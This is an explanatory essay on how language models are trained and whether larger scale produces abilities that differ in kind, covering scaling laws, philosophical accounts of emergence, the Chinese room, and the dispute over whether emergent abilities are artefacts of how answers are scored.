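# Can more text and bigger models change what a text predictor is? Scale, differences in kind, and the comparison with a well-read person

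## How a language model learns from text, and the two claims about size

A language model is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on very large language models. To build one, developers start with a network that outputs gibberish, pass trillions of words through it, and adjust it after each batch so that its predictions get slightly better. The resulting model can write essays, translate, debug software and solve math problems, even though the first and largest stage of its training consists only of prediction.

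Two common explanations for this are based on size. The first is that enough text and a large enough network produce a difference in kind, so that the big model does something small ones do not do at all. The second compares the model to a person who has read vastly more than any human could. Both depend on how training works, particularly on what it means for a prediction to get better.

### Tokens and parameters

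Language models process text in tokens. A token may be a single character, a fragment of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of 0.75 words per token for English, though the ratio varies from text to text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words of web pages into 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token.

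Every model has a fixed list of possible tokens (50,257 in Kaplan and colleagues' models). Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token on the list comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To write text, the program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the calculation again.

A neural network does the calculation. The program turns the tokens into rows of numbers, then multiplies and adds through many layers to produce probabilities. The adjustable numbers it multiplies by are the parameters. They start out random, and training sets them. The model stores whatever it retains from its training text in the parameter values, and it has no library of documents to look things up in.

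Many tasks can be written as text prediction. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), turns translation into an unfinished sentence, "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is ...", so that predicting the next words well means translating the phrase. Developers design the network's structure and training procedure, but they don't program the ability to translate. A new model's abilities are "discovered, not designed", a phrase that appears in CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University.

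### Scoring a prediction

Suppose the text so far runs "The capital of France is" and the next token in the training text is "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the prediction costs 0.69. At 0.9 it costs 0.11, and at 0.01 it costs 4.6. The rule behind these numbers is the negative natural logarithm of p, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came:

cost of one prediction = −ln p

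The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token, averaged over all the tokens in a body of text. Because it uses natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A network that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, which is roughly where training begins. A loss of 1.4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 25% for the right token.

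The loss measures only how well the model's predictions match the text. If a web page says Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model gets a better score at that point by putting its probability on "Sydney" than on "Canberra". No amount of training can bring the loss to zero, because writers often have several reasonable ways to continue. For example, "She opened the" could be followed by "door", "letter" or "window".

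### How training sets the parameters

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The program takes a batch of text, computes the model's probabilities for each next token, and works out the loss. It then computes the gradient for every parameter, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly, and moves the parameter a small distance the other way:

new value = old value − η × gradient

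Here η is the learning rate, a small number the developers choose. With a gradient of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.001, the parameter falls by 0.0003. In practice, developers refine this rule, for example by averaging the gradient over recent steps. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradients.

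Developers use the term pretraining for running this loop over a huge body of text, and post-training for everything after it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one current sequence. For each area, such as mathematics or coding, the company trains a separate copy of the pretrained model on high-quality examples from that area. The copy then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own attempts, a scoring system rates them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Finally, a single model learns to match the probabilities of all the specialised copies.

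Claims about "more text and bigger models" are mainly about pretraining, but AI companies have lately put much of their effort into a later stage of training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever larger pretraining to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of it, which produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. Whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the people whose writing it learned from is a separate question.

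### Kimi K2 in figures

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in 2025, with its parameters free to download. The model is a convenient worked example because Moonshot published its size, the amount of its training text and its loss curve together. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), it has 1.04 trillion parameters and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and reference material. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11.6 trillion words.

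Kimi K2 is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its layers contain 384 interchangeable blocks, and a selector sends each token through only 8 of them, plus one that every token passes through. The model therefore uses only about 32 billion parameters, some 3% of its total, for each prediction. At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

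The other qualification is that some of the 15.5 trillion tokens are machine rewordings of existing text rather than separate human writing. The developers had a language model rewrite good source material in different styles and from different perspectives, because repeating the same text many times brings diminishing returns. In a trial, an early version of the model scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, after ten passes over the original encyclopedia text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewordings. In the larger collections, the developers reworded each text at most twice.

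After the very start of training, the plotted loss of *Kimi K2* stays between 2.0 and 1.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of 14% to 27% for the right token. Larger open models have appeared since. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, and Kimi (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters for the successor, Kimi K3.

### What the scaling laws predict

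How much does the loss fall when the model or its text grows? Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained transformers (the network design behind nearly all of today's language models) with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When text was plentiful, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant fitted to the data. The loss followed a law of the same form for the number of training tokens, D, with an exponent of 0.095. Under a power law, each doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor. For parameters that factor is 0.95, so each doubling of model size lowers the loss by 5%. The curve was smooth over six orders of magnitude.

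Two years later a group at DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that takes parameters and text together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the last term is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text.

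With ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier group's use of one fixed training schedule for every run, which understated how well short runs could do. To test their finding, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on nearly everything than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used the same amount of computation but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

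Their published constants turned out to be slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the paper, and it emerged that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and it supports the ratio behind Chinchilla, about 20 training tokens per parameter, where the original constants implied about 70.

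Putting the two DeepMind models into the corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Of each figure, 1.82 is the floor. A difference of roughly 0.03 in loss accompanied a gain of more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The gain varied widely by subject. Chinchilla scored 70.4% in anatomy against Gopher's 56.3%, but 32% in college mathematics against Gopher's 37%. The mathematics result may be noise, but no one could have worked out either subject's result from the formula.

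The main limit of the scaling laws is that they predict loss, not abilities. Even their predictions of loss depend on the conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since different experimental conditions give different slopes. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) finds clear laws only where developers vary the parameters and the amount of text, keep the kind of text fixed, and measure loss on more text of that same kind. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that, as scale increases, accuracy rises steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and falls on a few.

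Some researchers dispute that task scores are so unpredictable. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) held the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and found that a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests. This result is useful for an existing test, but it does not predict which new abilities a larger model will have. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version holds that error falls as a power law of computation, a claim that an experiment could refute. The strong version holds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that no experiment can refute the strong version because it specifies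 neither the abilities nor the point at which they should appear.

### The two arguments

The case for a difference in kind, Argument A, begins from the weak version and tries to reach something like the strong one:

A1. More training text and more parameters lower a model's loss.

A2. Past some point, a model can reach a lower loss only by means of procedures that smaller models lack.

A3. Those procedures give the model abilities that differ in kind from the abilities of smaller models.

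Conclusion: enough text and enough parameters produce a difference in kind.

Argument A depends mainly on A2. The reasoning behind A2 is that shortcuts eventually stop working. A network can use a stored answer to predict the token after "2 + 2 =", but training text also contains sums of eight-digit numbers, most of which appear nowhere else. A network that predicts those answers reliably must be doing something like addition. Because easy predictions stop improving early, the remaining reductions in loss could come disproportionately from hard cases like these. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* similarly argues that small reductions in loss may matter far more than their size suggests. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, uses Argument A to explain why larger networks show new abilities and to predict that still larger ones will show more.

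Argument B, the well-read comparison, needs no formula:

B1. People who read more know more and can do more.

B2. A language model learns by reading.

B3. It has read vastly more than any person could.

Conclusion: a language model is like an extremely well-read person.

*Training on massive amounts of text offsets lack of exposure* uses the comparison of quantities in B3 to explain how a system that learned only from words can do so well without a child's experience of seeing and moving about. TidBITS's *Reading Doesn't Fill a Database, It Trains Your Internal LLM* (2026) compares a person to a model instead. The writer describes his own reading as a slow adjustment of weights (another word for parameters) and takes this as a reason to stop saving every article he might want again.

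## What would count as a change in kind

"A difference in kind" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others:

- An abrupt jump: some measured quantity hardly changes over a long range, then changes a great deal over a short one.
- An unpredictable change: someone who had studied only the smaller cases could not have forecast the larger one.
- A new internal procedure: the larger system reaches its results by a different method.
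- A new and simpler description: a few quantities are enough to predict what the whole will do, without following its parts.
- A practical threshold: past some point, people can use the thing for purposes it could not serve before.

### Water, sand and a faster calculator

Boiling water is the usual example of a change in amount becoming a change in kind. A heap of sand that grows grain by grain and a calculator that runs the same program faster are useful contrasts.

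| | Water brought to the boil | Growing heap of sand | Faster calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt jump | yes | no | no |
| Unpredictable from smaller cases | yes, from cooler water alone | no, given a small heap | no |
| New internal procedure | only loosely | no | no |
| New and simpler description | yes | yes | no |
| Practical threshold | yes | yes | yes |

Water expands by about 4% between 20 and 99 °C. At 100 °C, at sea level, it turns into steam that takes up some 1,600 times the room. No one could get that figure by extending a line through measurements of cooler water, but anyone who has watched a kettle boil knows roughly what will happen, so unpredictability depends partly on what the forecaster already knows. A short formula gives the steam's pressure from its temperature and volume, without tracking individual molecules, and the steam can drive a turbine. The nearest equivalent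 to a new procedure, since water doesn't carry one out, is a new arrangement in which molecules that used to touch fly about separately.

A heap of sand doesn't change abruptly as it grows, and anyone who has measured a bucketful can predict the shape of a truckload. Even so, the heap has a simple description that no single grain has. Dry sand settles at a slope of roughly 34 degrees whatever the size of the pile, so the height is about two thirds of the radius of the base. A builder can use this rule without knowing where any grain lies.

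For the faster calculator, only the practical threshold applies. If a machine takes 30 hours to calculate the weather 24 hours ahead, the forecast is useless because it arrives six hours late. A machine twice as fast finishes in 15 hours, nine hours before the weather it predicts, but the program and every number it produces stay the same.

None of these cases involves a new procedure in the full sense. A child who has memorised some sums and then learns to add column by column does change her method. Her marks may still rise slowly, because at first she uses the new method only occasionally and makes mistakes. A real change of procedure can therefore look gradual to someone who sees only the results.

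In *Emergence*, a review of the subject across several sciences, the physicist McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property by its novelty, meaning that the whole has it and the parts do not, as water is wet and a single molecule is not. He adds that no one has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for novelty. Small and large language models both meet his definition easily, since no single parameter can translate a sentence. Argument A, however, depends on a contrast between large models and small ones. Its premise A2 is that large models reach a lower loss by using procedures that small ones lack, so the change that matters most for it is a new internal procedure. A sudden rise in test scores or a new commercial use is at best indirect evidence of such a procedure.

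### Quantity into quality, from Hegel to Anderson

In the early nineteenth century, Hegel argued in *Science of Logic* that a thing's quality, what makes it the kind of thing it is, depends on its quantity. The quantity can vary within a certain range, but beyond that range the thing becomes something else. Hegel discussed the ancient puzzles of the heap and the bald head. Removing one grain obviously doesn't destroy a heap, and the same seems true of each grain after it, yet eventually there is no heap. He thought the mistake was to assume that changes in quantity never affect quality. He also thought that calling such a change gradual explains nothing. It lets us picture the old quality dwindling away, but we still need to explain how one quality becomes another.

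Hibben (1902), in *Hegel's Logic*, reports that Hegel used the temperature of water to illustrate the passage from quantity to quality. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, later turned this idea into a general law of nature. McTaggart (1910), in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, judged Hegel's whole treatment of the matter invalid because Hegel was not entitled to use the concept he started from. Even if one accepts Engels's law, it can't be used to predict whether or where a change will occur. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin made much the same criticism of the strong scaling hypothesis.

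The physicist Philip Anderson supplied the mechanism that Hegel and Engels lacked. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepts reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same fundamental laws. He rejects only its converse, the "constructionist hypothesis" that someone who knows those laws could reconstruct the universe from them. He argues that new properties appear at each level of size and complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

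Anderson's mechanism is broken symmetry. A system is symmetric if it looks the same from different viewpoints, for example in a mirror. His first example is ammonia, a small pyramid with a negatively charged nitrogen atom at the top and three positively charged hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of physics are the same for this pyramid and its inside-out form. The molecule doesn't stay in either form, because the nitrogen moves through to the other side by quantum tunnelling about 30 billion times a second. The only state that doesn't change over time is an equal mixture of both forms, which has no negative or positive end. So the unchanging state of this small system has the same symmetry as the laws.

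Anderson then moves to bigger molecules. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy as ammonia, turns inside out at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, should do so in theory, but no one has observed it at a measurable rate. Sugar, with about 40 atoms, never does. A sugar molecule from a living thing spirals one way and stays that way, even though the laws of physics don't favor left or right. The atoms in a large crystal can settle into an arrangement with a positive and a negative end, and the crystal is so big that it would not flip in the age of the universe. The crystal lacks the symmetry of the laws that govern it, so a physicist who wants to predict how it will behave has to start from the lopsided structure.

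The difference between ammonia and a crystal is real, and a new description captures it, but the change happens gradually across the molecules in between. Perfectly sharp transitions exist only in the N → ∞ limit, an idealised system with infinitely many parts. Three, four or ten particles circling one another do not have a definite shape, such as a football or a plate, and real atomic nuclei only approach one. The new behaviour can still be explained. Physicists eventually explained superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold metals, although it took them 30 years after they had every fundamental law they needed.

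Anderson did not claim that large things obey new fundamental laws, or that his account of crystals carries over to minds or societies. He wrote that there "may well be no useful parallel" between the simplest physical cases and complex cultural and biological ones, except that taking a system apart is generally easier than predicting it from its parts. In a later essay, *Is Complexity Physics?* (1991), he warned against forcing ideas about complexity from different sciences into one overall theory.

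This defeats one quick objection to Argument A, that a bigger network made of the same kind of parts can only give more of the same. But it does not support A2. The atoms in a crystal are interchangeable and no one has adjusted them individually, whereas training adjusts each parameter of a language model separately, using trillions of words that people wrote.

### The objection of Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell

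That disanalogy is central to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). The three, all affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, think AI researchers use the word "emergence" far too loosely. They mainly criticize the 2022 definition by Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it. They argue that emergence in the older scientific sense requires at least a coarse-grained description, but not a sudden change. Such a description replaces the details of the parts with a few summary quantities and still predicts what the system will do. Their example is fluid dynamics, which predicts the flow of water from bulk properties without tracking individual molecules.

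They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: as parts of a generic sort accumulate, a new internal organisation arises that has a short description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
- Compression: the system forms condensed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or more cheaply.
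- Novel bases: the system finds a small internal "alphabet" of elements from which it can build up a great many cases.
- Generalisation: abilities that the system gained on one task help it with different tasks.

The other half of their framework is about where complexity comes from. In a "knowledge-out" system, such as a crystal or a gas, many simple parts following simple rules produce something intricate that no one put in. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, the intricate result comes largely from an intricate environment. A language model that writes good legal prose was trained on a great deal of it. If extensive training has in effect programmed a property into the system, they write, "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent".

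They don't rule out emergence in knowledge-in systems, and they give flocking as an example. Evolution shaped every bird, but a coordinated flock still results from each bird keeping its distance, matching its neighbours' direction and staying near the group. In such cases, though, they insist on knowing both the local mechanism and the global property, so observing the system's behaviour from outside isn't enough to establish emergence.

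This is why a jump in a test score does not persuade them. Water boils when one quantity, its temperature, crosses a threshold, whereas the "scale" of a language model stands for trillions of interdependent tokens and parameters, all of which may differ between the small model and the large one. A sudden rise in the score may also reflect memorised examples or shortcuts that fail elsewhere. And a program that lacks only its final control loop does nothing useful until someone adds the loop, so its scores would show a transition even though the rest of the program was already there. They would count a change inside the network as evidence of a change in kind. They mention one candidate, from a study in which the loss fell sharply just as the network acquired a new internal structure for syntax, one that also seemed to have a simpler description.

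Their last distinction, between emergent capability and emergent intelligence, is more contestable. A calculator is very capable, they say, but it can't modify any of its rules to do a new job. Intelligence, they argue, does "more with less". Physicists, for instance, took one compact idea, the inverse square law, and extended it by analogy from gravity to electric charge and sound. A gifted mathematician is often poor at calculation but applies a modest stock of ideas widely. They also cite experiments in which monkeys and humans learned sets of paired symbols. Both could reach the same pattern of brain activity by long trial and error, but humans could also reach it within minutes after one sentence of instruction. Language models seem to them to do "more with more", because the models need enormous networks and enormous amounts of text and energy.

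This seems right as a description of what people admire in human thought, but it fails as an objection to Argument A because A3 is about abilities. A system that solved new problems wastefully would still have solved them. Refusing to call it "intelligent" would not refute any premise of Argument A.

The charge that no emergence has occurred is more serious, and the best reply uses the critics' own conditions. The eight-digit sums used to support A2 are again a useful example. There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, which makes 8.1 quadrillion possible sums. To store every answer, Kimi K2 would have to fit nearly 8,000 of them into each of its 1.04 trillion parameters. Column addition needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. A network that could reliably add any pair would therefore have compressed its training text into something like a procedure. That procedure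 would meet the compression condition, because it is a condensed representation that the network uses. It would meet the novel bases condition, because it builds all the answers from a few reusable elements. If the same routine also served inside a tax calculation or a computer program, it would meet the generalisation condition too. The fact that the sums came from human text would not matter, just as it does not matter that evolution shaped the birds.

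Krakauer and colleagues allow for this possibility. They discuss Othello-GPT, a small network that seems to have built an internal picture of a game board from lists of moves, as a possible case of emergence through compression, though they doubt that the evidence is strong enough. Limited space keeps a network from storing everything, but it doesn't force the network to learn a general procedure, because rough rules of thumb that work for common cases and fail on rare ones also save space. Only experiments on actual networks can show which of the two training produces. In the view of Krakauer and colleagues, a network that had merely learned to add would be a calculator, and it would have to adapt its procedures to new tasks to count as intelligent.

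### The Chinese room and the luminous room

Other critics hold that no procedure, however general, would amount to understanding. The best-known argument for this is a thought experiment in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He uses the rulebook to choose which characters to hand back when others come in, going only by their shapes. People outside regard the incoming papers as questions and his papers as answers, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle still doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that its understanding is "zero" rather than partial.

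The most common answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does the understanding. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and does all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still knows no Chinese.

When we picture the man in Searle's Chinese room shuffling cards and understanding nothing, we are picturing something much smaller than a large language model, so our intuition about him may not be a reliable guide to one. Searle was writing about programs that answered questions on short stories set in restaurants. If the rulebook were Kimi K2, each token would take about 64 billion steps of arithmetic, at two operations per active parameter. A man who did one step a second without sleeping would need some 2,000 years to produce a single token. Searle answers the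 systems reply by having the man memorise the rulebook, which here would mean memorising a trillion numbers.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland built a parallel case to show what can go wrong. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, set out Searle's argument, as he had by then formalised it, next to an argument about light:

| Chinese room | Luminous room |
|---|---|
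| Programs are formal: they work on the shapes of symbols. | Electricity and magnetism are forces. |
| Minds have contents: their thoughts mean something. | The essential property of light is luminance. |
| Working on shapes is not enough to produce meaning. | Forces are not enough to produce luminance. |
| So programs are not enough to produce minds. | So electricity and magnetism are not enough to produce light. |

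James Clerk Maxwell proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man pumping a magnet up and down in a dark room produces such waves, but he moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for anyone to see them. A critic at the time might have seen that the room stayed dark and wrongly concluded that Maxwell's theory was false.

The luminous room shows that we can miss a property in a slow or small case that is plain in a fast or large one, so failing to see any understanding in the Chinese room is poor evidence that there is none. It also shows that Searle's argument depends almost entirely on the third line of the table, and the Chinese room only makes that line feel obvious.

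Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that his Chinese room does not understand Chinese. They thought rule-following programs like the ones he attacked had poor prospects, and put their hopes in networks modelled on the brain. Searle argued against those too, by imagining a gymnasium full of people who each play the part of a nerve cell. Churchland and Churchland reply that the gymnasium is far too small, because a faithful simulation of a brain would take at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They say that such a system might well think, and that this should be the default assumption, but they don't guarantee it.

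Philosophers also disagree about whether slowness matters in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Daniel Dennett holds that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, since a creature that works out too late how to escape a predator is not intelligent in any practical way. Tim Maudlin disagrees, arguing that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, that would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. Both seem to be right, because Dennett is describing a practical threshold, like that of the weather forecast, while Maudlin is asking whether the process inside has changed.

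The same distinction creates a problem for anyone who uses the luminous room to support Argument A. Speeding up the magnet does not turn one process into another, because the same equations describe the waves at every frequency, with no jump anywhere along the scale. The line between dark and bright depends on what human eyes can detect. If understanding were like light, a tiny language model would have a faint trace of it and a huge one would have more. That would be a difference of degree with a practical threshold. Anderson's crystals are a better comparison for a difference in kind.

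Searle can also deny that the cases are parallel, because he thinks symbols have no meaning until somebody outside the system gives them one, whereas waves behave the same way whatever anyone thinks of them. His critics answer that a running computer is a physical machine with effects of its own, not a list of symbols. David Chalmers makes this point with a parody of Searle's argument, in which recipes are only symbols, symbols are not enough to make a cake crumbly, and so following a recipe cannot produce a crumbly cake.

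None of this proves that a large enough program understands anything. Maxwell's theory predicted which waves would be visible, and physicists could test it. We have no such theory of understanding, so no one can calculate how big or fast the Chinese room would have to be to understand, or whether any size would be enough.

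## Whether abilities appear suddenly, and how small gains add up over long tasks

The dispute about sudden abilities began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which plotted test scores from five families of models against the computation used to train them. On eight tasks, the smaller models did no better than guessing, even as training computation grew many times over, and then the larger models did much better. The researchers called these abilities emergent and said that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

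The testers used few-shot prompting: they put a few solved examples in front of the question and let the model continue the pattern, without changing its parameters. The tasks included unscrambling the letters of a word, answering questions in Persian and taking the MMLU exam. The best-known case is arithmetic. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report how well OpenAI's GPT-3 added two three-digit numbers. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

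In Word in Context, another of the eight tasks, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the network's design or its training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, beat chance once it had 540 billion parameters.

According to Quanta Magazine (2023), about 5% of the tasks in one large round of tests showed jumps like these, while scores on others rose smoothly or didn't rise at all. An ability also isn't tied to a fixed model size. In results collected by Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers, but models with as few as 40 million parameters got better at eight-digit sums when developers trained them to write out the intermediate steps.

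### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is n tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the chance of getting the first two right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is

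score = pⁿ

Because the loss on a token is −ln p, a loss that falls smoothly means a p that rises smoothly. The score does something else:

| Chance of getting each token right | 4-token answer | 10-token answer | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 70% | 24% | 3% | about 0 |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 90% |

For a ten-token answer, raising p, the chance of getting each token right, from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from 0.1% to 35%. The first half of that improvement, from 0.5 to 0.7, adds less than three percentage points, so on a graph the model seems to be learning almost nothing.

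We can run the formula backwards on GPT-3's sums. If we treat each answer as three digits, although some have four, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% mean accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. That rise is much less dramatic, especially since the last step covers a thirteenfold increase in model size. But "less than 1%" could mean 0.1%, which is what a model would get by guessing every digit. In that case, the accuracy per digit would have jumped from 10% to 43% while the model roughly doubled in size. A test of 200 questions can't settle this, because a model with a true score of 0.1% would get all 200 wrong about four times in five.

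Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, the jumps in performance became steady improvements. They also set many more questions and found that even the small models got some sums completely right, more often than guessing would allow. This is good evidence that the smaller models had some ability to add. It is weaker evidence that the ability grows smoothly with size, because they tested no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters and would have missed a jump in that range.

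Multiple-choice tests exaggerate the suddenness of gains in a different way. The model gets 1 if it gives the right option the highest probability and 0 if it doesn't. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1. If many questions are about equally hard for the model, it starts getting them right at about the same model size, and the total score jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that pooling easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold.

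Schaeffer and colleagues examined an existing list of emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% appeared under only two scoring rules, multiple choice and an exact match of the whole answer. Those rules are very common, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use them. The group's other check is more convincing. They took tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. They also created jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough score.

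Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers was already improving at model sizes where the scores were flat. They considered the explanation incomplete, partly because several of their jumps were on classification tasks, which don't require a long, fully correct answer. The multiple-choice argument covers some of those cases, but only where the probability of the right option was rising gradually before the jump.

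The formula also doesn't show why p rises. Accuracy per digit could go from 50% to 90% because a network has learned to carry or because it has picked up better rules of thumb, and pⁿ would be the same in both cases.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that people often care about the harsh score, since a program that almost runs is not much use, and that for many tasks no gentler measure is available. It also suggests that hindsight bias may play a part, because researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump and know where to look. This seems right to me as a point about forecasting, but it has no bearing on what happened inside the network.

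### Thresholds that survive a gentler score

If scoring alone explained sudden gains, a continuous measure would improve steadily from the start. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 tasks and plotted the scores against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, whether they had reached it through more parameters or more text.

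On eight of the tasks, scores rose from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, models of every size scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained.

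Their treatment of the Brier score also shows a weakness in using it as evidence of smooth progress. On a question with four options, a model that always gives each option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. Before the threshold, the models' scores improved but never beat this uninformed strategy. A model can reach that level just by no longer giving wrong answers high probability, so its Brier score can improve smoothly while it learns nothing about which answers are right.

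Scores climb gradually after the threshold, so it is a bend in the curve. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so it can't be compared with the loss of Kimi K2. It is unclear why four such different tests share a threshold. The multiple-choice format can't be the reason, because the mathematics problems are open-ended and a multiple-choice reading test improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests are harder than the others, and they don't guarantee that further thresholds exist at lower losses.

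Another weakness of most graphs of this kind is that they show only one training run for each model size. A number called the seed determines a run's random starting parameter values. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of different seeds. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so a network could pass only by applying what it had learned to longer numbers.

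At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually. Suppose 30% of networks succeed at one size and 60% at the next. A laboratory that trains one network of each size may well see a failure followed by a success, and report that the ability emerged at the larger size. Another laboratory using different random seeds could see no sudden change between the same two sizes.

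Zhao and colleagues checked whether their own scoring had produced the two groups by measuring the loss on the worst token in each answer, which is continuous, instead of counting exact answers. The two groups still appeared. The researchers also found a minimum size for success. Networks with only one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, although they were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on. With eight attention heads per layer (the components that combine information from different tokens), success first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most seeds succeeded.

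They then tried something similar with Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They made 80 copies of each model, reset the last part of each copy to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with some multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When those questions made up 10% of the mixture, the scores of the 500-million-parameter copies split into two groups, while all the 1.5-billion-parameter copies scored at chance level or better. The two groups differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format at all, which is a less impressive ability than adding 40-digit numbers.

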